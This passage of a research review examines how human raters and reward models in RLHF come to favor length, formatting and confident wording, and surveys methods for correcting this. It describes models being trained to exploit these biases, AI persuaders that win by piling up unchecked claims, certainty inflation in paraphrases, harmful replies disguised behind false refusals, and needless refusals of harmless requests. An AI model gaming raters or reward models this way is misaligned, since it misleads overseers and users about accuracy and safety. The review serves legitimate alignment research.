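Other researchers have tested length and stated confidence more directly. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Kim and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right.

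*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 20 specialists rated passages from research papers. Overall, the specialists found the passages clearer and more exciting after GPT-3.5 had polished them.

A model that rewrites a text may make its claims sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a sentence as to lower it. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one round of paraphrasing and 40% after five. These percentages are approximate because another language model judged the certainty, and people often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain.

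Belem and colleagues did not test how readers reacted, but changing "may" to "is" changes a claim's meaning, and a rater who sees only the rewritten version cannot notice the change. People who use a model to summarize safety findings can catch such changes by checking the summary's firmest statements against the original.

The largest recent study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), reports experiments in which people discussed British policy questions by text with an AI model or a human persuader. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did.

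The advantage seems to come from the number of claims the models made. Their messages were about 294 words long, compared with 54 for the debaters, and they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

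Confident wording did not explain the advantage. The AI models used fewer hedges than people did, but also fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for both made no difference. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, which suggests that some of the apparent preference for long answers is a preference for answers that make many claims, true or not. These results don't contradict the finding by Hosking and colleagues, because changing someone's opinion on a policy is a different task from getting an error past a rater.

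When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would do little to help a developer, since raters judge answers immediately.

### When people rate safety

Studies that ask people to judge safety usually compare models or training methods without deliberately varying how answers are presented. *SEDATE* (2026) asked annotators which of two answers was safer and, separately, which was more coherent. *SHARD* (2026) asked crowdworkers which was more harmless and which was more helpful, and *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) had four annotators with experience in safety evaluation rate safety and helpfulness separately. Asking about these qualities separately is good practice, but it doesn't show whether a clear or helpful answer also seemed safer than it was.

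*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) told annotators to ignore stylistic polish and consider whether a reply would materially help someone cause harm. To test whether such an instruction works, researchers would need to show annotators the same harmful content at different levels of polish.

The closest thing to such a test is the human checking in the studies of automated judges by Eiras and colleagues and by Gao. A new style or an opening refusal rarely misled the people who checked the replies. Careful readers may therefore be harder to mislead about harm than about facts, since they can see a threat or a slur in the text but need outside knowledge or a search to find a false statistic.

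If this explanation is right, presentation should matter more when the harm is also hard to check. A rater untrained in chemistry can see that a reply describes a method for making a poison, but can't tell whether it would work. They might overestimate the danger of a confident, detailed reply that is wrong and underestimate the danger of a brief one that is right. The studies described here did not test this.

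### Designing a rating task

#### Give raters enough time

Raters in the reading task by Wen and colleagues had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The people who originally determined the correct answers had no time limit. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 to check a pair of answers for errors. The median rate was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a crowdworker in the second experiment had to look for seven types of error in both answers.

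Neither study varied the time limit, so they don't show how much a longer limit would have helped. A developer can test a time limit by giving a random sample of the answers to similar raters without one. If these raters approve fewer wrong answers, the limit is too short. Another warning sign is that raters routinely use all the time available, as they did in the reading task.

Asking raters how confident they are won't reliably identify rushed mistakes. After RLHF, raters more often approved wrong reading answers with 100% confidence.

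#### Ask separate questions, preferably of different people

A single quality score lets length or fluency make up for falsehood. Wu and Aji therefore repeated their comparisons with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. This helped GPT-4, which rated short correct answers at 1158 for accuracy and long answers with several minor errors at 993, reversing its earlier preference. It didn't help the crowdworkers, who gave short correct answers and short answers with major errors nearly the same accuracy ratings, 963 and 955.

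Asking separate questions can fail because raters don't keep them apart. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, evaluators confused correctness with depth, even though they were academics and the form explained each criterion. Answering one question can also affect the answer to the next. Hosking and colleagues found that an answer's errors affected people's overall scores more when they had just checked it for errors. This could be useful if the developer wants the overall score to reflect accuracy, but it means the two ratings are not independent.

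Having different people answer each question prevents one rating from influencing another, but someone rating only safety can still be impressed by good writing. To detect this, a developer can include answers that are accurate but irrelevant, or safe but badly written. If the irrelevance lowers accuracy scores or the bad writing lowers safety scores, raters are not judging the criteria separately.

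#### Require evidence of fact-checking

Raters can still miss factual errors in assertive answers when they are told to check facts. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to use Wikipedia or Google, but the crowdworkers reported factual errors in only 2.2% of assertive answers. A flat payment per item may have discouraged checking, because a rater who skips the search earns the same amount in less time.

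Paying raters for accuracy may help, but it won't solve the problem alone. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, and their raters still approved most of the wrong answers the model gave after RLHF. It would probably be better to have raters select the main claims in an answer and record a source that supports or contradicts each one, so that a supervisor can see whether they checked. If raters report fewer errors as answers become more assertive, but a careful check of the same answers finds no such drop, the raters are relying on tone.

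#### Provide source material and check the reference answers

Raters need the material that would show whether an answer is right. An experiment by Chandna and colleagues illustrates this with a reward model in place of a person. Training raised accuracy to 72% when the reward model had the full passages, but accuracy stayed near chance when it did not. The model being trained also had the full passages only in the first case, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward model's access.

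A reference answer is quicker to use than a long source, but it may be wrong too. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers human-written reference texts along with answers from four models. The crowdworkers marked factual errors in 8.3% of the references and in 4.2% to 6.9% of the models' answers, depending on the model. They were unreliable at finding errors, so this doesn't prove that the references were worse, but a specialist should still check references before raters use them. For safety, a useful reference might be a specialist's list of the details that would make a reply dangerous.

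If raters often approve answers that conflict with the reference, either the raters are ignoring the reference or the reference is wrong. A specialist can review a sample of these cases to find out which.

#### Train raters on the errors they need to find

The graduates recruited by Wu and Aji were much better than the crowdworkers at rejecting major errors, but they still rated long correct answers 133 points above short correct ones. The two groups differed in education and perhaps in how carefully they worked, so it isn't clear why the graduates were better at rejecting errors. The graduates judged only 200 comparisons, about 33 for each version of the answers, so small differences between their ratings mean little.

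General education does not guarantee that raters will judge fluent, confident answers well, as the academics in the study by Oliveira and colleagues show. Training should use fluent, confident examples of the errors that matter, then test raters on new examples. If trained raters still miss more errors in long or assertive answers than in short or cautious ones, the training has not removed the bias.

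#### Plant realistic errors

Many rating tasks include attention checks, but these can be too easy. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, when one of two answers had been written for a different request, raters scored it lower than the other more than 97% of the time. This showed that they were paying attention, but not that they could find a factual error in a relevant answer.

Planted errors provide a better test if they resemble real ones. A developer can put the same error into a confident and a cautious version of an answer, show the versions to different raters, and compare how often they catch it. The comparison measures the effect of tone, and the catch rate can also correct the raters' estimate of how common errors are:

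true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose raters catch 20% of planted errors, wrongly flag 1% of correct answers, and report errors in 4% of all answers. The true error rate is then about (4 − 1) ÷ (20 − 1), or 16%. The formula works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier to find, the corrected rate will be too low. For example, raters would probably catch planted advice to drink ten cups of coffee more often than a real error such as a slightly wrong date.

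Agreement between raters can't replace this test. Two raters who each flag 2% of answers must agree on at least 96% of all answers, however many errors they both miss. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was a respectable 0.64, where 1 means that raters always agree. In the second experiment, similar crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%.

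## How reward models come to favor length and formatting

If the preferred answers in preference data tend to be longer or more heavily formatted, a reward model may learn to reward those features, and RLHF can then exaggerate them. Most of the research measures helpfulness or correctness. The RM-Bench benchmark also covers safety, but it does not test how reward models score harmful replies that sound safe.

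### How preferences become a score

Raters usually choose between two answers without saying how much better the winner is. To turn these choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward, and the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on *d*, which is A's reward minus B's:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

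This formula is the logistic function. Answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 raises the chance to 73% and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. During training, the reward model scores both answers in a pair and is adjusted so that the formula gives a higher chance to the answer the rater chose. The training data record the rater's choice but not the reason for it, so the model can come to reward any feature that chosen answers tend to share.

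Suppose answer A is worse than answer B by 0.8 in substance but 300 words longer, and the reward model has learned to add 0.5 for every 100 words. A's reward is then higher by −0.8 + 1.5 = 0.7, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 67% of the time. Based on substance alone, it would predict 31%. An extra 160 words would be enough to cancel the difference in substance.

A reward model could learn to add 0.5 to an answer's score for every 100 words from raters with only a mild preference for length, who choose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time when it is 100 words longer. These raters still choose the shorter answer 38% of the time, but the reward model scores the longer one higher every time.

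### From a mild skew to much longer answers

To measure this process from beginning to end, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained reward models on three sets of helpfulness preferences, then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. The WebGPT preferences came from people comparing answers to open-ended questions, the Stack Exchange preferences from upvotes on technical answers, and the RLCD preferences from a language model that generated both the conversations and their labels.

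| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before RLHF | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer after RLHF | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT data had the mildest skew toward longer answers, but the reward model trained on it had the strongest correlation with length. This may be because the model could learn little else from the data. It predicted only 61.5% of the WebGPT preferences correctly, compared with 70% for the Stack Exchange model and 80% for the RLCD model on their own data. On most training pairs, the reward models barely favored either answer. When they strongly favored one, it was usually the longer one, including in most cases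 where they were wrong.

Removing the skew from the data did not always remove the bias. Singhal and colleagues balanced the RLCD pairs so that longer answers no longer had an advantage, but the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

RLHF adds a second round of amplification. The training balances reward against a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original way of answering. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the theoretical best result. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward / penalty strength), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

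Singhal and colleagues set the penalty at 0.04. If two answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.5 more reward, the formula makes it about 270,000 times as likely as the other. Real training stops well short of this, but the formula shows why a small reward for length can change almost every answer. At a penalty of 0.12, the ratio would be about 65, and the model trained with that penalty gave WebGPT answers that averaged 120 tokens instead of 230.

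To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained. That figure is rough because the new answers were so much longer that few had a counterpart of similar length, but even with the stronger penalty, only 15% of the gain remained. The share was higher on Stack Exchange, perhaps partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

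The researchers also replaced the reward model with a simple rule that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. Models trained this way beat the original models in 56% to 64% of comparisons, almost exactly as often as models trained with the real reward models. Language models imitating human raters judged these comparisons and may have favored length too. But when the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, those picks won only 48% of comparisons, even though they were longer than the answers from the model trained on the rule. Training for length therefore seems to have improved the answers in other ways, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

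### What newer reward models favor

Reward models can learn to favor other features besides length. In 2025, Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers to test length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They compared people's choices with those of four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

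Overall, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of those that tested lists. The LLM judges chose the more agreeable answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The disagreement rates may be slightly too high, because people could declare a tie, and the paper counts a tie as a disagreement if the model favored the answer with more of the feature.

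All four reward models were trained on the same public dataset, Skywork, so the researchers checked 2,500 of its pairs for skew. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. This slight skew seems to have become a much stronger preference in the reward models, although people chose jargon less often than that in the controlled pairs. The evidence of amplification is weaker for lists. When only one answer in the training data used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. People chose lists more often than that in the controlled pairs, and the reward models' preference there was close to theirs.

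Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. After further training on these pairs, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by about 4 or 5 points for siding with the user and for lists. The new pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so they may have taught the models to penalize it rather than ignore it.

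Some newer reward models penalize length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 180 words and a correct answer in two versions, one of about 170 words and one of about 480. If length had no effect, a model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with either version. An older model did better when the correct answer was long, but several of the four newer ones did worse. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' results to training data that developers had selected to counter the preference for length. A small language model wrote the long versions, so the padding may also have made some of them worse answers.

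All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Preference data may be one source of this bias, since human raters also tend to score assertive answers higher.

### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models can recognize a correct answer when a wrong one looks better. For chat questions, they had a model insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For math and programming, they had GPT-4o answer each question several times, then kept one right answer and one wrong one.

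Each answer appears in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. The benchmark pairs every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one and sorts the nine pairings into three levels of difficulty.

| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer: short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
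| Correct answer: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct answer: formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A preference for length or formatting raises the Easy score and lowers the Hard score. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. It gave 4.47 to a version with one wrong word, "entanglement" instead of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version with the same error, so the added length changed the score far more than the error did.

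The short versions are summaries, so they lose information as well as length. Correct chat answers, for example, shrank from about 350 tokens to 40. Some preference for the detailed versions would therefore be reasonable if both answers were correct.

The table gives scores for five reward models, as percentages of pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Scores published | Easy | Normal | Hard |
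|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 2025 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 2026 | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on older Skywork data | 2026 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

The first model had the best average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than guessing on Hard pairs. The next two rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a new model trained on 26 million carefully selected preference pairs, plus others whose labels had been reversed. It has the same 8-billion-parameter base model as the first, so its much higher Hard score must come from the data and training method.

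The fourth model's scores appear in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). The last row is from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), in which Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model on the public dataset that Bharadwaj and colleagues had examined. That model's gap between Easy and Hard is as large as those from 2024, so developers who train on ordinary public data can still get a strongly biased model.

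A reward model can score well on RM-Bench and still have a length bias elsewhere. Fein and colleagues found significant length biases in all five models they tested, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. One of those three had scored 97.0% on RM-Bench's Easy pairs and 86.5% on its Hard pairs.

A benchmark also doesn't show everything that RLHF will exploit. Two reward models can rank every pair of answers in the same order but differ in how far apart they score them, and RLHF responds to the size of the gap between scores. Training can also produce answers unlike any in the benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model with a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model and a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident, and it got fewer open-ended factual questions right. When it was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy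 stayed about the same as before training.

Reward models' RM-Bench scores do seem to be related to how the language models trained with them behave. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models and found that those with higher Hard scores on chat questions produced language models whose results depended less on style. Four reward models are too few to establish how strong the relationship is, and experiments that plant a known bias in the data can test cause and effect more directly.

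### Safe replies and safe-sounding replies

RM-Bench's safety portion has two parts. For 284 harmful requests, the correct reply is a refusal and the wrong one gives harmful information. For 157 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the correct reply is helpful and the wrong one is a refusal. The Gemma 2 9B reward model had these scores:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
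|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Harmless requests | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |

Style made little difference when this model scored a refusal against an openly harmful reply. It mattered more for harmless requests, where the model scored a needless refusal above a helpful reply in a quarter of the Hard pairs.

Reward models trained on other data can do far worse on harmful requests. Liu and colleagues tested reward models that shared a 13-billion-parameter base model but were each trained on 60,000 examples from a different dataset. The one trained on Anthropic's preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness chose the refusal in 89% of Easy pairs and 88% of Hard ones, where the harmful reply was longer or more formatted than the refusal. The one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, chose the refusal in 87% of Easy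 pairs but only 8% of Hard ones. It had apparently learned so little about harm that style decided most of its choices.

Trying to remove a length bias can also damage a reward model's judgment of refusals. Wang and colleagues reweighted their training pairs to reduce the influence of length and formatting. The overall Hard score rose by 14 points, but the Easy score on harmless requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. They traced most of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was rejected in favor of an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had helped teach the model not to refuse harmless requests, but the new weights made them count for less. When the researchers restored the pairs' normal weight, the drop in the Easy score shrank from 44 points to 13.

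Even a perfect score on this part of RM-Bench would not prove that a reward model can recognize a harmful reply. A model could earn that score by judging from the request alone whether a refusal is appropriate, then checking whether the reply sounds like one. Liu and colleagues suggest that reward models do well on safety because they are more aware of harmful content, but this shortcut could produce the same result. The benchmark doesn't include harmful replies disguised as refusals, such as the chemtrail tweets that followed an apology.

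A high score on one safety benchmark may not show that a reward model judges safety reliably. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that an older reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scored 96.9% on the safety portion of RewardBench 2 but 59.9% on the harmlessness portion of another benchmark, RMB. The benchmarks use different tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable, and neither benchmark isolates the effect of presentation.

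There appears to be no direct evidence on whether reward models favor safe-sounding replies. The studies by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant and by Zhou and colleagues, which added apologies and false refusals to harmful replies, tested LLM judges and guard models but no reward models. The direction of any effect is also hard to predict. Wang and colleagues found 5,850 pairs in the Skywork data in which only one answer contained a refusal phrase. That answer had lost in 59% of them, so the data do not favor refusals in general. A reward model could still learn to favor refusal phrases after harmful requests, where a false refusal would do the most damage.

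Developers could test whether a reward model favors false refusals by having it score three replies to each harmful request: a plain refusal, a harmful reply, and the same harmful reply with a false refusal in front. If the third reply scores higher than the second, the false refusal is raising the score. If it also scores higher than the first, RLHF could teach a model to disguise harmful replies instead of refusing. Developers should also check whether false refusals become more common during training, because even a small reward for them could have a large effect.

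## Reducing length and format bias in reward models

Developers can reduce a reward model's preference for length or formatting by changing its training data or objective, or by adjusting its activations or scores after training. Each approach has worked on some fixed tests, but RLHF with a reward model that passes such a test can still produce a different bias. Most of the evidence concerns helpfulness and correct answers, with a few results on refusals.

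### Length penalties and ODIN

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every character or token:

corrected reward = reward − penalty rate × length

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a length penalty of 0.001 per character on FsfairX, a 2024 reward model with about 7 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, the penalty raised accuracy from 49.8% to 59.6% on Hard pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or more formatted, but lowered it from 88.4% to 82.4% on Easy pairs, where the correct answer is longer or more formatted. Overall accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

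A penalty can perform worse when it is used to train a language model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar penalty while training Llama 3.1 8B. The model's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 83.9% to 76.0%, and its average on nine benchmarks fell from 62.8% to 61.4%. A fixed penalty applies equally to padding and to steps the answer needs.

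ODIN, a 2024 method, gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for everything else, so that RLHF can use the second alone. It discourages a linear correlation between the second output and length. Li and colleagues point out that linear correlation can miss more complicated relationships. For example, a reward model that preferred medium-length answers to both short and long ones might show no linear correlation with length.

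### Changing the training data

Patterning, which Wang and colleagues applied to reward models in September 2026, gives every preference pair a weight that determines how much the pair counts in training. The developer only needs to know which benchmark results should change, not which pairs are biased. The method has five steps.

1. Train a reward model on the ordinary data.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of its parameters that fit the training data about as well.
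3. For each training pair, calculate whether the versions that fit it better also do better on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. These relationships form a table called the susceptibility matrix, χ.
4. Choose a target change in the benchmark errors and calculate the weights that should produce it.
5. Train a new reward model with those weights.

The formula in step 4 is

weight of pair *j* = 1 + α × (χ⁺ × target)ⱼ

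where χ⁺, the pseudo-inverse of χ, finds the smallest change in the weights that should reach the target, and α sets the strength. The main target was (2, −1, −2), which means more error on Easy pairs and less on Normal and Hard ones. Making Easy results worse is deliberate, because a reward model that favors length gets some of those pairs right for the wrong reason. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

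The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. The finer target used separate goals for chat, code, math, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound alarming.

| | Ordinary training | Main target | Finer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench, Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Harmless requests only, Easy | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
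| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The finer target avoided nearly all the loss in performance on harmless requests. That loss came from giving too little weight to pairs in which a full answer beat a short refusal. However, the finer target improved less on Hard pairs and lost more on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. With the main target, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat questions but only from 29.1% to 29.4% on code. Easy accuracy on chat fell to 65.5%, so the gap between Easy and Hard nearly disappeared. But accuracy was higher, at 74.3%, on Normal pairs, where both answers have the same style, so style may still have mattered. The reward model may have favored the longer answer in some pairs and the shorter one in others.

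Patterning weighted the pairs by more than response length. When the researchers used length alone, the reward model overcorrected, doing better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, and it lost more accuracy on RewardBench 2 than it did with patterning.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Calculating χ took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, and each target then requires another round of training. However, developers can reuse the weights on related models. The weights from Gemma 2 9B raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 on the 27-billion one, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. The results may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the outcome, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

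### Changing the training objective

The method that Li and colleagues published in December 2025, called DIR, keeps the data and changes what the reward model learns from it. Its objective is to maximize

I(predicted preference; answers) − λ × I(predicted preference; cue)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike a linear correlation, it captures relationships of any shape. The cue could be which of the two answers is longer, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

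Mutual information is too hard to calculate directly, so DIR estimates it with a small classifier. Training repeats these steps for each batch of pairs:

1. The reward model processes both answers, and the program subtracts one internal representation from the other.
2. The classifier learns to predict from this difference which answer is longer.
3. The program calculates a debiasing loss, which is high if the classifier gives a pair's true label a much higher probability than it gives labels taken from other pairs.
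4. The program adjusts the reward model to reduce its usual preference loss plus λ times the debiasing loss.

The reward model therefore learns to predict preferences from a representation that contains less information about length.

With λ at 1, the correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench fell modestly, from 0.533 to 0.468. As with Patterning, a stronger correction mostly shifted accuracy from Easy pairs to Hard ones. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased Hard accuracy from 47.9% to 64.4% but lowered Easy accuracy from 88.9% to 74.9%. Average accuracy across the three difficulty levels stayed at about 70%, and accuracy on the original RewardBench dropped.

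After RLHF with the corrected reward model, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3% with a standard Skywork reward model. Its answers to a set of chat questions averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline. DIR increased the time needed to train the reward model from 50 to 67 minutes.

#### A planted formatting bias

Li and colleagues also tested DIR on a bias whose source they knew. To about 71,600 preference pairs, they added false ones in which an answer in bold or in list form beat the same answer without the formatting. The false pairs made up 0.7% of the data for bold (roughly 500 pairs) and 1.4% for lists (roughly 1,000). The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted answer. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time.

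| | Ordinary training | False pairs removed | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 89.0% | 49.0% | 51.2% |
| Lists | 92.5% | 52.5% | 52.0% |

A few false pairs can have such a large effect because their answers differ only in formatting, so the model can learn nothing else from them. But these percentages measure how often the model preferred formatting, not how strongly. If the test answers also differed only in formatting, a tiny bonus for bold text could produce the same percentages.

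DIR lowered accuracy on one of RewardBench's four parts from 98.3% to 93.0% but raised it by 6.5 to 8.7 points on the others. Removing the false pairs lowered accuracy on all four parts, by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that removing biased pairs harms a reward model. The drop is surprising because the false pairs contained no information about quality. It could be random variation between training runs, or a preference for formatting may have helped on a benchmark whose better answers tend to be formatted. Developers should still remove labels they know are false.

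### Changing a finished reward model

#### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. To find how it represents length, they give it long and concise correct answers to the same questions and average its final-layer activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction, *p*. For each new answer with activations *h*, they calculate

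*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

and the reward model scores the answer from *h*′. In two dimensions, if *p* pointed east, this would set the east-west coordinate to zero and leave the north-south one alone.

They tested the correction on their math problems by measuring how often each reward model scored a correct answer, whether concise or long, above a wrong one. The table shows this accuracy in percent before and after the correction.

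| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Long, before | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The correction reduced both bias against long answers and bias toward them. The four newer models undervalued long correct answers less than before. DeBERTa's accuracy on long answers fell to about the level of guessing, because its earlier success had come entirely from preferring longer answers.

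The same method nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging a correct answer, which had been 22.6 points. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly with the length correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and did not change with the hedging correction.

Agreement with the user was much harder to correct. On one set of questions, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted a user's wrong suggestion 36.5% of the time before the correction and 16.0% after it. But the correction also made the model less likely to accept a correct suggestion on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, with the rate falling from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction that represents agreement apparently also carries useful information.

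#### Resetting individual neurons

CIRM, the method Shinoda and colleagues proposed in April 2026, targets several style cues at once: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. The researchers ran a reward model on 500 examples and calculated how closely each neuron's activation tracked each cue. They then selected the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations, less than 2% of the total. When the model scores new answers, CIRM replaces those neurons' activations with their median values, so they no longer respond to differences between answers.

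CIRM had a small effect on RM-Bench accuracy. With GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, Hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and Easy accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.2%. With FsfairX, Hard accuracy fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off between Easy and Hard pairs, but this may be partly because it changes accuracy so little.

CIRM looked more useful when the researchers used FsfairX to choose preferred answers for training Llama 3 8B. They compared the trained model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. The adjusted win rate estimates how often the trained model would win if answer length didn't affect the judgments.

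| Correction to FsfairX | Win rate | Adjusted win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 46.9% | 44.0% | 1,881 |
| CIRM | 51.2% | 39.5% | 2,345 |

CIRM improved both the ordinary and adjusted win rates but hardly shortened the answers. The length penalty shortened them by a fifth and produced the best adjusted win rate, but it lowered the ordinary win rate.

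SteerRM, another 2026 method, suppresses internal features that respond to formatting. Wang and colleagues compare it with Patterning and cite its results on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, where it raised Hard accuracy by 10.3 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.5 without retraining the model.

### When one correction creates another bias

A correction can reduce the bias it targets and still make a language model worse. Lamparth and colleagues named this problem *reward bias substitution* in May 2026. RLHF reinforces whatever raises the reward, so if a correction reduces the reward for one cue, training may make the language model rely on another cue that the reward model still scores highly.

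A length penalty lowers the scores of hedged answers because hedges add words. Reward models already tend to score these answers lower even without the penalty. Dropping "I'm not entirely sure" can therefore raise a model's reward during training both by shortening the answer and by making it sound more confident.

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training Llama 3.2 3B with one of the Skywork V2 reward models and a length penalty:

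corrected reward = reward − λ × tokens ÷ 100

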